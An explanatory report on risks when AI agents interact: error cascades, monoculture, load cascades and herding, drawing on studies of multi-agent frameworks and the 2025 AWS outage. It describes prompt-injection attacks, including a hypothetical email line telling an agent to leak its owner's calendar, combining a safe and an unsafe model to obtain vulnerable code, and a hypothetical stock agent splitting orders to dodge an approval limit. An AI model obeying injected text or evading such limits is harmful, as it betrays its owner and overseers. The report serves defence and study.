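# Risks from AI systems that communicate with one another: cascading failures, self-spreading attacks and drained devices

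## What can go wrong only when AI systems communicate?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a messaging service. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another. Companies build some of these systems on purpose. For example, one agent might sort customers' complaints and pass the technical ones to another. Other systems form by accident, when two people's agents end up writing to each other or using the same server. Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm that appears, or grows much worse, when agents can affect one another. Mistakes can pass from agent to agent, hostile instructions can spread, and many agents can use up a resource they share.

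### Two assistants arrange a meeting

Suppose Ana asks her AI agent, which has access to her email and calendar, to find an hour with Ben, a colleague in another city. Her agent looks up her free hours and emails Ben to offer Tuesday at three. Ben's agent opens the email, checks his calendar, accepts, and buys him a train ticket. Neither Ana nor Ben reads the messages. People already run software that can do this. OpenClaw, an agent program that went viral in the first half of 2026, works across its owner's email, calendars, files and other accounts, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

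Ben's agent decides what to do next based on its context, which is all the text the model can read at that point, whatever its source. Here the context contains Ben's standing instructions, his calendar entries and Ana's email, one after the other. The email arrived through a channel, which is anything that can carry one agent's output to another, such as a message, a shared file, a web page or a software package repository.

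An outsider could add a line to the email thread ordering that Ben's whole calendar be sent to a strange address. Ben would dismiss it, but his agent may comply. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent takes it for an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the weakness is so hard to fix. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can ensure that nothing a visitor types runs as a command. A language model has no such division. It receives one run of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers can train a model to rank some text above the rest, or mark off outside material, and both make attacks less likely to succeed. But he thinks there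 is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way programmers fixed SQL injection, the similar attack on databases.

Email is only one of the links between the two assistants, and the type of link matters for what can travel along it.

A direct message can carry an error or a malicious instruction. For example, Ana's agent might misread her calendar and offer Ben's agent a time when she will be on a plane. Ben's agent cannot check her calendar, so Ben would pay for a useless ticket.

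Shared storage can spread the same two things, with a delay. Suppose both agents keep notes in a project folder. A wrong date or an injected line stays there until someone removes it, even if a correction goes out by email. Agents that open the file weeks later take it in, including agents whose owners never wrote to Ana.

AI agents can exhaust a shared resource, even one that carries no text. If 200 employees each have an agent, and each agent provisionally holds three meeting rooms while it negotiates, the company needs 600 rooms. If it has fewer, nobody can book a room, even though every agent has acted sensibly. Agents can exhaust servers, budgets and a phone's battery in the same way.

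### Cutting the links

A risk comes from interaction between agents if cutting the links between them would remove the harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws a similar boundary by excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

If the agents can't communicate, Ana's agent still misreads her calendar, but Ben doesn't end up with a wasted ticket. The misreading is therefore a single-agent fault, and the wasted ticket is the multi-agent part of the harm. A web page that tricks an agent into leaking its owner's files is also a single-agent problem, however serious, because it would work even if every other agent were switched off. It becomes a multi-agent problem when the agent passes the instruction on to others, as a self-replicating prompt makes it do.

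For this test to work, "links" has to mean more than messages. Hammond and colleagues ran a small driving experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. They trained one copy on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions that call for pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without the special training failed in 2. Each trained model followed its own rules correctly, and the shared road linked them. Telling each other which side to take would have helped, so too little communication can cause a multi-agent failure as easily as too much.

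A person can also be the link between AI systems. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones and others in which a malicious user splits a job between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one with few built-in safeguards. When the task was to produce vulnerable code, either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the two together succeeded 43% of the time. Safety tests of each model on its own would have missed this risk.

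Monoculture, in which systems built on the same model or software share the same weaknesses, does not fit the test neatly. Five copies of a model will misjudge the same odd input even if they never communicate, so cutting the links between them does not prevent the error. The harm becomes a group harm only when someone relies on the copies to check one another and counts their agreement as evidence. Monoculture also helps attacks spread, because a trick that works on one agent will probably work on its neighbour.

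### Two ways of sorting the failures

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal, as in the driving test. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ; they use the word broadly, so that it takes in war and lawsuits but also the overuse of a common resource. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, and here their cases include pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. Beneath these three failure modes they put seven risk factors, conditions that make one or more of the failures likelier:

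- information asymmetries, where one agent knows what another does not (Ben's agent cannot see Ana's calendar);
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours agents with bad dispositions;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents adapt to one another and set up feedback loops;
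- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they then have to carry out;
- emergent agency, where the group acquires abilities or goals that no member has;
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks that need many agents or that exploit the connections between them.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, has a narrower scope. It covers only agents that a single organisation owns and configures. This ought to be the easy case, since nobody inside the organisation is an enemy and one management sets all the goals. The paper's premise is that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", and it describes six ways in which the collection can fail. The examples below are hypothetical and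 come from the paper. The last column applies the weakest form of the link-cutting test, which removes the messages and leaves everything else in place.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example from Reid and colleagues | If only the messages stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's lapse becomes the premise of the next agent's work | A forecasting agent reads 10,500 units as 105,000; others buy materials and book trucks to match | The misreading stays, the purchases go |
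| Communication failures | A message changes meaning on the way | A grid agent calls a substation "stable"; a publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout | The harm goes |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on one model share a blind spot | Five fraud detectors all miss the same scheme | The harm stays |
| Conformity bias | Agents strengthen one another's weak claims | A panel of strategy agents falls in behind the first one's social-media plan | The harm goes |
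| Deficient theory of mind | An agent takes no account of what others know or will do | One agent receives a sales forecast and stocks up on games consoles, while another raises their price by 250% | The price rise stays, the bulk order goes |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents with separate targets work against each other | A stock agent splits its orders into $9,999 lots to stay under a $10,000 approval limit that a cash-flow agent set | The harm stays; they fight through the order book |

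Two of the six risks, monoculture collapse and mixed motive dynamics, would remain even if the agents exchanged no messages, so monitoring their messages may not be enough to make them safe.

Both schemes have gaps. Because Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals, an agent that misreads a number doesn't fit any of their three failure modes. They acknowledge this and treat incompetence and vulnerability under the risk factors, where "error propagation" is one item within network effects. They set aside the problem of getting a single agent to pursue the right goals, and they say almost nothing about the benefits of many agents. They also say that their seven factors overlap. Emergent agency is the least developed factor. It is the only part of their taxonomy without a case study, and they call their discussion of it speculative.

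Reid and colleagues leave out attackers and open markets, which removes most of what makes a self-spreading instruction dangerous. If Ben worked for one of Ana's suppliers, the meeting would already fall outside their scope. They also prioritize unreliable agents over deceptive ones, treat security and privacy briefly, and do not rate how bad any of the failures would be, because they say severity depends on where a company uses its agents. They briefly mention that several agents voting on an answer can correct one another's mistakes, so connecting agents sometimes lowers the risk, a point the rest of this literature tends to skip.

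Neither scheme was based on much experience of real failures. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, the summary published with the taxonomy in February 2025, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Five months later, Reid and colleagues wrote that public reports of failures were scarce, and suspected that companies were keeping quiet to protect their reputations.

### How far a fault travels

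Lists of failure modes do not indicate whether a given fault will touch two agents or two million. For that, the useful quantity comes from the study of epidemics. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents or machines that each affected one affects. In its simplest form it is a product:

R = contacts per affected agent × chance that a contact is affected

Take a faulty message that each affected agent passes to 3 others, each of which has a 30% chance of accepting it. Then R = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. One affected agent leads on average to 0.9 more at the first hop (a hop is one step of spread, from one agent to the next), then to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the second hop, 0.73 at the third, and so on downwards. The expected total, including the agent that started it, is

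1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 1/0.1 = 10.

The outbreak reaches ten agents and dies out, with no help from anyone.

If the chance rises to 40%, R becomes 1.2, each hop is larger than the last, and the sum no longer converges. The growth looks harmless at first. On average the tenth hop adds about 6 agents and the twentieth about 38, but the fiftieth adds about 9,100. An increase of ten percentage points in the chance that an agent accepts a bad message thus turns a spread that stops at ten agents into one that slows only when targets run short. Adding a fourth contact at the old 30% has the same effect, since 4 × 0.3 is also 1.2. A company that connects its agents more densely can therefore push R above 1 even if no agent becomes more likely to accept a bad message.

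These are averages, and single outbreaks vary a great deal around them. If the first agent has 3 contacts, each with a 40% chance of being affected, it affects none of them in 0.6³, or about 22%, of cases. When later hops are included, an outbreak from one agent has a 56% chance of dying out by itself, even though R is above 1. A test in which nothing spread is therefore weak evidence that nothing can spread.

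The formula assumes that each affected agent meets others at random, that those others are not already affected, and that the chance of passing the fault on is the same at every contact. Real systems break all three assumptions. In many company systems one agent, the orchestrator, hands out work to the rest, so it may have fifty contacts where the others have one, and the spread depends heavily on whether the fault reaches it. Agents in a closed team keep writing to the same few colleagues, so many messages go to agents that are already affected, which slows the spread. In a monoculture, where all the agents run on one model, a given text may fool nearly all of them or nearly none, so "40%" reflects how likely the attacker is to find a text that works more than the chance at any one contact. R also measures reach but not damage. It fits errors and instructions, which pass from one agent to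 another, far better than it fits exhaustion, which affects everyone who depends on the resource at once.

### How many agents have such links

The number of contacts per agent depends on how people deploy agents, and there are good figures on the use of agents but poor ones on the links between them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in yearly revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey did not establish whether those agents communicated with one another.

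The best-documented standard for connecting agents from different makers is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. A2A connects agents to one another, while the Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and databases (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an exchange works. An agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card, proves its identity and sends a message. The first agent either answers at once or opens a task, which it can pause to request more information, and then returns a document or data. The second agent sees only what the first sends back, not its reasoning, memory or tools, so it is in the same position as Ben's agent with Ana's calendar.

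Over 150 organisations back the A2A standard, according to *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), published in August by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the standard. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) gave the same figure in April, so the count is a poor guide to growth. Specific uses are more informative. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand work to agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that they can start messages and calls.

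Much less is visible publicly. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains for *We Have All the Cards* and collected 310 agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This surely undercounts A2A use, because companies can share cards privately with partners, where a scan won't find them. But it suggests that few agents are publicly advertised yet. *We Have All the Cards* also points out that a card is itself a channel. Its name, description and list of skills are free text, and they enter the context of the agent that is choosing which other agent to use before any work begins.

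Agents can also meet without a standard, through ordinary email, files and websites, and nobody has a good count of those meetings. OpenClaw gives a rough idea of how many agents could take part. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet, many because their owners had misconfigured them. Moltbook, a social network for agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports that within days it had more than 32,000 registered agents and a misconfigured database had exposed their private messages and access keys. Some of this interest was a fad. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of add-on skills in OpenClaw's public registry nearly doubled in 91 days, but that by the end of the study people were creating new ones more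 slowly than at the spring peak.

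## How does one agent's mistake become a failure of the whole group?

In an error cascade, one component's fault makes others fail in turn. Among language-model agents, the fault can be a single false sentence. One agent writes it, the next accepts it as true, and a few handoffs later the whole team's work depends on it. Engineers often build teams of agents in the hope that several will catch mistakes that one would miss. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that teams can either catch errors or spread them. The number of agents seems to matter less than whether any of them has evidence of its own.

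### One false sentence in a team of four

Suppose a retailer asks four AI agents to write a program that forecasts its sales. An analyst writes the requirements, a designer plans the program, a coder writes it, and a reviewer approves it. The analyst's files include an old notice that the sales records will move to a new database in March. The retailer cancelled the move, but nobody deleted the notice.

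The analyst writes that the records are in the new database. It has a document that supports this and no reason in its context to check, so it expresses no doubt.

The designer quotes the sentence. It receives the requirements but not the notice, so it cannot see that the source was old or that the move was only a plan. Nobody assigned it the extra step of checking.

The coder relies on the false statement that the new database holds only a small test sample, and adds a step that scales the figures up. The statement itself appears nowhere in the program, but the scaling step makes the forecast worthless, and the program still runs without crashing. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal.

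The reviewer then defends the mistake, because the program matches the design and the design matches the requirements. If a person objects that the records never moved, all three documents contradict the objection. They are not independent evidence, though, because the design and the program repeat the mistake in the requirements.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) defines this process exactly. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. The coder meets the second condition. A team has reached false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

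### When an error grows

Xie and colleagues draw each agent as a point and add an arrow from agent j to agent i whenever j's output goes into i's context. This is the dependency graph. They write it as a table, A, in which the entry a_ij is 1 if there is an arrow from j to i and 0 if there is none. For one false claim, s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted it at round t. One round later the probability is

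s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − ∏_j (1 − β · a_ij · s_j(t))]

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from reading one affected agent's output, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops the claim in a given round because it forgets, corrects itself or checks. The product (∏) is the chance that none of the agents that an agent reads passes the claim on, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one does. With β = 0.26, an agent that reads three affected colleagues adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.74³, or about 59%. The model treats the three chances as independent, even if all three colleagues took the claim from one source.

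While few agents have adopted the claim, the formula simplifies, and the error grows if

β · ρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue. It measures roughly how much the graph multiplies a message each round. In a group of four where everyone reads everyone, each message reaches three others, so ρ(A) = 3. In a star, one hub exchanges messages with three workers who never read one another. A claim goes from the hub to three workers, and all three send it back, so the number of copies triples every two rounds and ρ(A) = √3, or about 1.73. The ratio βρ(A)/δ acts as the reproduction number, so an error spreads when the ratio is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. For a group chat of four agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.26 and δ at 0.10. The ratio is then 0.26 × 3 / 0.10 = 7.8, so an error there should spread fast.

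The criterion misses errors that spread through one-way chains, a very common layout. In these chains no message comes back, so ρ(A) is zero and, by the formula, no error can grow at any value of β. An error can still move down the chain one hop at a time, and in the tests below it reached most or all of the agents in two chains. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

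The evidence for the model is also fairly thin. It was fitted to data from five agents passing around a meaningless codeword for five rounds, with 20 trials per layout. The curves match closely, but a model with two adjustable numbers will often match four data points, and repeating a codeword is easier than accepting a false claim. The model fitted logs of the paper's simulated attacks less closely, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

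### Six frameworks and three weaknesses

Xie and colleagues then tested six popular frameworks, software kits for building teams of agents. In each, they planted one error in the agent that first receives the team's work, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. In a separate test, they put a false claim in an ordinary message and disguised it as company policy or a security warning.

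| Framework | Layout | Agents that adopted the planted error | Final products that the disguised message corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain; roles work in a fixed order | 89% | 85–100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain; later roles read all earlier documents | 100% | 77–100% |
| AutoGen | Group chat that everyone reads | 100% | 95–100% |
| CAMEL | Role-play dialogue with a shared history | 100% | 98–100% |
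| CrewAI | Star; a manager directs the workers | 100% | 32–52% |
| LangGraph | Star; a supervisor picks the next worker | 100% | 98–100% |

They call the weakness in the third column cascade amplification. The teams' reviewers or quality checkers did not reliably stop the error once it had started to spread.

Topological fragility means the damage depends on where the error starts. In the two star frameworks, an error planted in the hub reached every agent, but an error planted in a worker reached only 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because the hub often did not pass it on. Mistakes are therefore most damaging at the hub, which is also the best place for a filter.

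The last weakness the researchers describe, consensus inertia, is that errors become harder to remove over time. When they corrected an error at step 2, the team had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of polluted work. The average rose to 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This is the least convincing of the three results, because a later correction will nearly always have more work to undo, and the figures do not show whether the agents resisted correction.

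The 100% figures show how far an error travels once an agent is committed to it, not how often agents commit to errors. Xie and colleagues wrote the planted error into the first agent's system instructions, the text that a model learns to treat as most authoritative. When they put the false claim into an ordinary, undisguised message instead, it corrupted almost none of the final products in almost every setting. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it corrupted 46.7%. So these teams filtered out most crude falsehoods, but failed when the falsehood looked like a legitimate message from another agent. CrewAI did much better than LangGraph with the same star layout, so how a framework routes and reuses messages matters too.

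### Tracing every claim

*From Spark to Fire* proposes a software layer that intercepts each message between agents, splits it into single claims, and compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims and their origins. The layer passes claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and an order to rewrite. For claims that do neither, the operator chooses one of three settings. The fastest forwards them with a warning tag, the middle one checks only those that come from hubs, and the strictest checks them all against outside evidence.

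Xie and colleagues tested this layer on three of the frameworks under plain and disguised attacks. The final product stayed clean in 89% of runs on the fastest setting and 94% on the strictest, and nearly all of these clean products were usable. In a related test with no protection, about 2% stayed clean. The averages slightly overstate how well the layer works because they include plain attacks, which mostly fail anyway. Its worst result on the strictest setting was 77%, for LangGraph when the attacker posed as a security team.

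Simpler defences did badly. When each agent reviewed its own message before sending it, 32% of products stayed clean. Two existing guards, one that screens whole messages and one that restricts which agent may act next, kept 79% and 76% clean, but largely by halting the work, so only 11% and 16% of runs ended with a product that was both clean and usable. When Xie and colleagues switched off parts of their own layer so that it could still check claims but not hold them back or return them, 3% of products stayed clean, hardly better than with no defence.

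The strictest setting used 57,610 tokens per clean and usable product and took 218 seconds, compared with 12,749 tokens and 92 seconds for self-review. It also used a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A company whose agents work on unfamiliar questions may not have as good a source to check against.

### How much the final answer suffers

An agent can repeat a falsehood that makes no difference to the result. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (November 2026), Yu, Lu and colleagues measured whether the final answer was right. They ran the same questions with and without an added error, on three open Qwen models and six kinds of team: a chain, a vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh in which agents exchange messages freely. The questions came from HotpotQA, a question set whose answers each require facts from several documents.

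A factual error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when it was in the shared task and reached every agent that read it, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it. Much of the larger loss is not a cascade, because the agents would have misread the task even without exchanging messages.

Most of the gap between this result and the 100% spread in the first study comes from the methods. Xie and colleagues planted their error in an agent's standing instructions and counted the agents that adopted it. Yu and colleagues altered an agent's input and counted wrong answers. The closest comparison is with the undisguised messages in the first study, which also suggest that one agent's ordinary mistake usually does limited harm. Both studies found that the same error does very different amounts of damage in different teams. With the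 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, an error in the shared task cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%, but the feedback loop's only from 34% to 28%.

The largest model, with 122 billion parameters, had the best accuracy on clean questions in every setup, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared task.

Yu and colleagues also built a model of how errors spread, called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). For each agent, REPA estimates how much a change in the task or in another agent's message alters the agent's input, and how much the altered input changes the agent's output. A separate AI model scores these changes on four scales: factual errors, invented content, departures from the sources, and irrelevance. REPA multiplies the estimates along each path from where the error enters to the final answer, then adds the results for all the paths.

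As a simplified example, suppose there is only one kind of error and each agent passes on half of any error it receives. Through a chain of three agents, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 of the error remains. If the last agent also reads the first one directly, that shorter path adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the total triples to 0.375. Because REPA adds up a finite number of paths, it can handle one-way chains, where the criterion from the first study gives zero.

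REPA was good at ranking setups from least to most fragile, but much less good at predicting the size of the effects. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression that predicted the final output directly from the initial error. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, barely below the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. On ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' own benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten settings that range from DNA to the Roman Empire, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 but fell to 0.50 in one setting. The results also call for caution because, in the prediction tests, the scoring model saw information about which error the researchers had injected, along with an instruction to ignore it.

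### Failures that nobody planted

Experiments with planted errors show what can spread, but not how often teams of agents fail in normal work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary runs of seven popular frameworks, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure by closely reading 150 logs, then applied that list to more than 1,600.

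The 14 kinds fall into three groups. The first is faults in system design, such as vague instructions and poor delegation. The second is misalignment between agents, which includes breakdowns in communication and agents working toward conflicting aims. The third is missing or inadequate verification, which best explains why the false sentence spreads unchecked through the retailer's team. Many of the systems had a verifier, but its checks were often superficial. A verifier may confirm that a program runs without checking whether it does what the customer wanted. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task improved results.

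Those failure rates are for systems from early 2025, and better models should have lowered them. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough, because a badly organised team can fail even when every member is capable. Their list does not settle that argument, because it records where a run went wrong but not how far any one false claim spread.

A newer and larger study gives a clue about how agents come to agree on something false. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 kinds of failure. Sycophancy (agreeing in order to please) and stubborn refusal to revise were both among the rarest. In the retailer's team, too, no agent gives way in an argument; the false sentence gets through because no agent disputes it.

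### The layout of the team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared layouts by testing 260 combinations of model, task and layout, with the same tools and token budget for every layout. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and fixing software.

| Layout | Tasks solved | Errors from missing context | Coordination failures | Trace-level "error amplification" |
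|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 15.8–25.2% | none possible | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers joined at the end | 37.0% | 24.1% | 0% | 17.2 |
| Peers who debate | 47.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 46.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator plus messages between workers | 45.2% | not given | 12.4% | 5.1 |

The 17-fold error amplification for independent agents in the last column measures the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the agents' logs. It does not mean that these agents give 17 times as many wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues compare failed tasks instead, teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Failure rates calculated from the average success rates in the table give a ratio of 1.18 (63.0/53.4) for independent agents and roughly 1 for every other layout.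 Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification figure had no significant effect on performance.

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more realistic limit. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job, each part is wrong with probability p, and any uncaught error makes the whole job fail. If the errors are independent, the team fails at most n times as often as an agent that does one part. Four agents with a 5% error rate fail 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often. If a hub catches three quarters of the errors, each part is wrong 1.25% of the time and the team fails 4.9% of the time, about as often as one agent. The main experiments of Kim and colleagues used teams of at most four, so a true 17-fold rise in failures would exceed this limit. The comparison is a little unfair to teams, because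 one agent doing all four parts at the same error rate would also fail 18.5% of the time.

The kind of task mattered more than the layout. On financial analysis, where agents can study filings, news and operations separately, a team with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. The teams split simple jobs into unnecessary parts and spent their budgets on messages. Overall, teams performed 0.3% worse than single agents on average. The most robust finding was that teams help little, or do harm, once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks.

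### Do more agents catch more errors?

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) argues for achieving reliability through redundancy and consensus rather than better individual agents. The arithmetic is sound if the agents' mistakes are unrelated. For example, if five agents are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them will be right 94% of the time.

Now suppose that half of their mistakes have a common cause, such as a misleading document that all five have read. On a tenth of the questions, all five vote for the same wrong answer. Voting then lowers the error rate only from 20% to 11%, and adding more voters cannot bring it below 10%. Agents that run on the same model (a monoculture) probably share many mistakes even without a common document.

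Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of five agents reached 89% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, because a vote can discard one bad answer before anything depends on it. Their own independent agents did not vote. The system just joined their answers together, so the poor result for that layout is no evidence against voting. In tests by Yu and colleagues, which included voting and debate, an error that reached all the agents did more harm than an error that reached one, for every model and every kind of team.

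Review helps when the reviewer has something to check against. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, teams in which an orchestrator or peers checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while teams of independent agents made 4.6% more. With review, the reduction reached 31.4% on financial analysis, where the outputs were structured figures that are easy to verify. The reviewing teams still solved only about as many tasks as a single agent, probably because their messages used tokens they needed for the work.

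Self-review can fail when a falsehood is disguised. In MetaGPT, self-review kept only 5% of products free of a false claim that looked like company policy. An agent that rereads the same context finds the same support for the claim.

Discussion among agents can remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. On another question, the later agents in a chain committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence. These two cases show that such failures happen, but not how often.

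Mixing different models in a team, which might make their mistakes unrelated, has produced poor early results. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-research task. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

Yu and colleagues got a larger improvement by retrieving relevant documents and giving them to a single agent chosen by REPA. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, with 16% more tokens. Giving the same documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to one, and was slightly less accurate with the largest model. The test questions had no planted errors, so it is still unknown whether one well-informed agent can also stop a falsehood that the other agents have already accepted.

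## Could automated systems bring down markets or computing services together?

An error cascade requires a false statement for agents to pass along, but automated systems can also bring one another down when every message between them is true, or when they exchange no messages at all. In a load cascade, one part of a system fails and its work moves to the other parts, which then fail under the extra load. In herding, many systems receive the same signal and make the same move at once, so a small disturbance becomes a large one. Both mechanisms can occur in programs much simpler than language models, as a cloud outage in 2025 and a stock-market crash in 2010 show.

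### Enough capacity, and still a collapse

Five servers together answer 400 requests a second. A load balancer, a program that distributes work, splits the requests equally among the running servers. Server A can handle 90 requests a second, B 95, C 110, D 140 and E 210. A hardware fault then stops A.

| Servers running | Requests per server | What fails next |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 80 | A, from the hardware fault |
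| B, C, D, E | 100 | B, which can handle 95 |
| C, D, E | 133 | C, which can handle 110 |
| D, E | 200 | D, which can handle 140 |
| E | 400 | E, which can handle 210 |

After A stopped, the other four servers could still handle 555 requests a second between them, well above the 400 arriving. They failed because the load balancer split the requests equally, regardless of each server's capacity. If it had rejected 20 of the 400 requests, each server would have received 95, which B could have handled, and the cascade would not have started.

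Retries can keep a system down after the original fault has gone. If a server finishes 10 jobs a second and each job expires after 60 seconds, the server can handle a queue of up to 600. With 900 jobs waiting, a new job would take 90 seconds to reach the front, so it expires first and its sender submits it again. The queue does not shrink, and the server spends all its time on work that nobody can use any more, which engineers call congestive collapse.

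### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its Northern Virginia region began to fail on the night of 19 October 2025, and most services took until the following afternoon to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to two copies of the same program interfering with each other.

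Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up new plans for the addresses, and three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply them. The copies work independently so that the system can keep working if one fails.

That night one Enactor was unusually slow. Before starting, it had confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, but while it worked through the addresses, the Planner produced many newer plans. A faster Enactor applied the latest of these and then began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote DynamoDB's entry with its outdated plan, and the fast Enactor's clean-up deleted that plan because it was so old, leaving the entry empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The deletion also left the records inconsistent, which stopped every Enactor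 from applying a new plan, so people had to repair the records by hand.

Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m., but the disruption went on for almost twelve more hours. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases ran out while the database was down. When it came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines running the software, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. all the leases were in place.

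By then a backlog of network settings had built up. AWS's automation put new virtual machines into service before their settings had arrived, so some health checks failed even though the machines were healthy. The automation took these machines out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This constant switching overloaded the health-check system. The overload triggered an automatic failover (a switch to backup capacity), which removed more working machines. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, and the working machines returned to service.

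So the programs meant to protect the service caused much of the damage. A smaller failure during the outage shows why such protection is hard to design. AWS had built its customer support site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not activate and the site locked out legitimate customers.

The outage reached well beyond Amazon and crippled the messenger Signal for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover and limit incoming work based on queue length. Both changes restrict what automation can do in a short time, and such limits would matter just as much if an AI agent were making the decisions.

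### Ten funds and one falling price

Herding can happen even when there is no shortage of capacity. Suppose ten funds hold the same share, and each fund that sells pushes the price down by another 1% of its starting value. If every fund sells once the price has fallen 2%, a 2% dip makes all ten sell, and the price ends up 12% down. If instead one fund sells at 2%, another at 4%, another at 6% and so on, the same dip makes only the first fund sell. The price settles at 3% down, which isn't enough to trigger the next sale.

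The funds never communicate. The price links them, as the road linked the two driving models.

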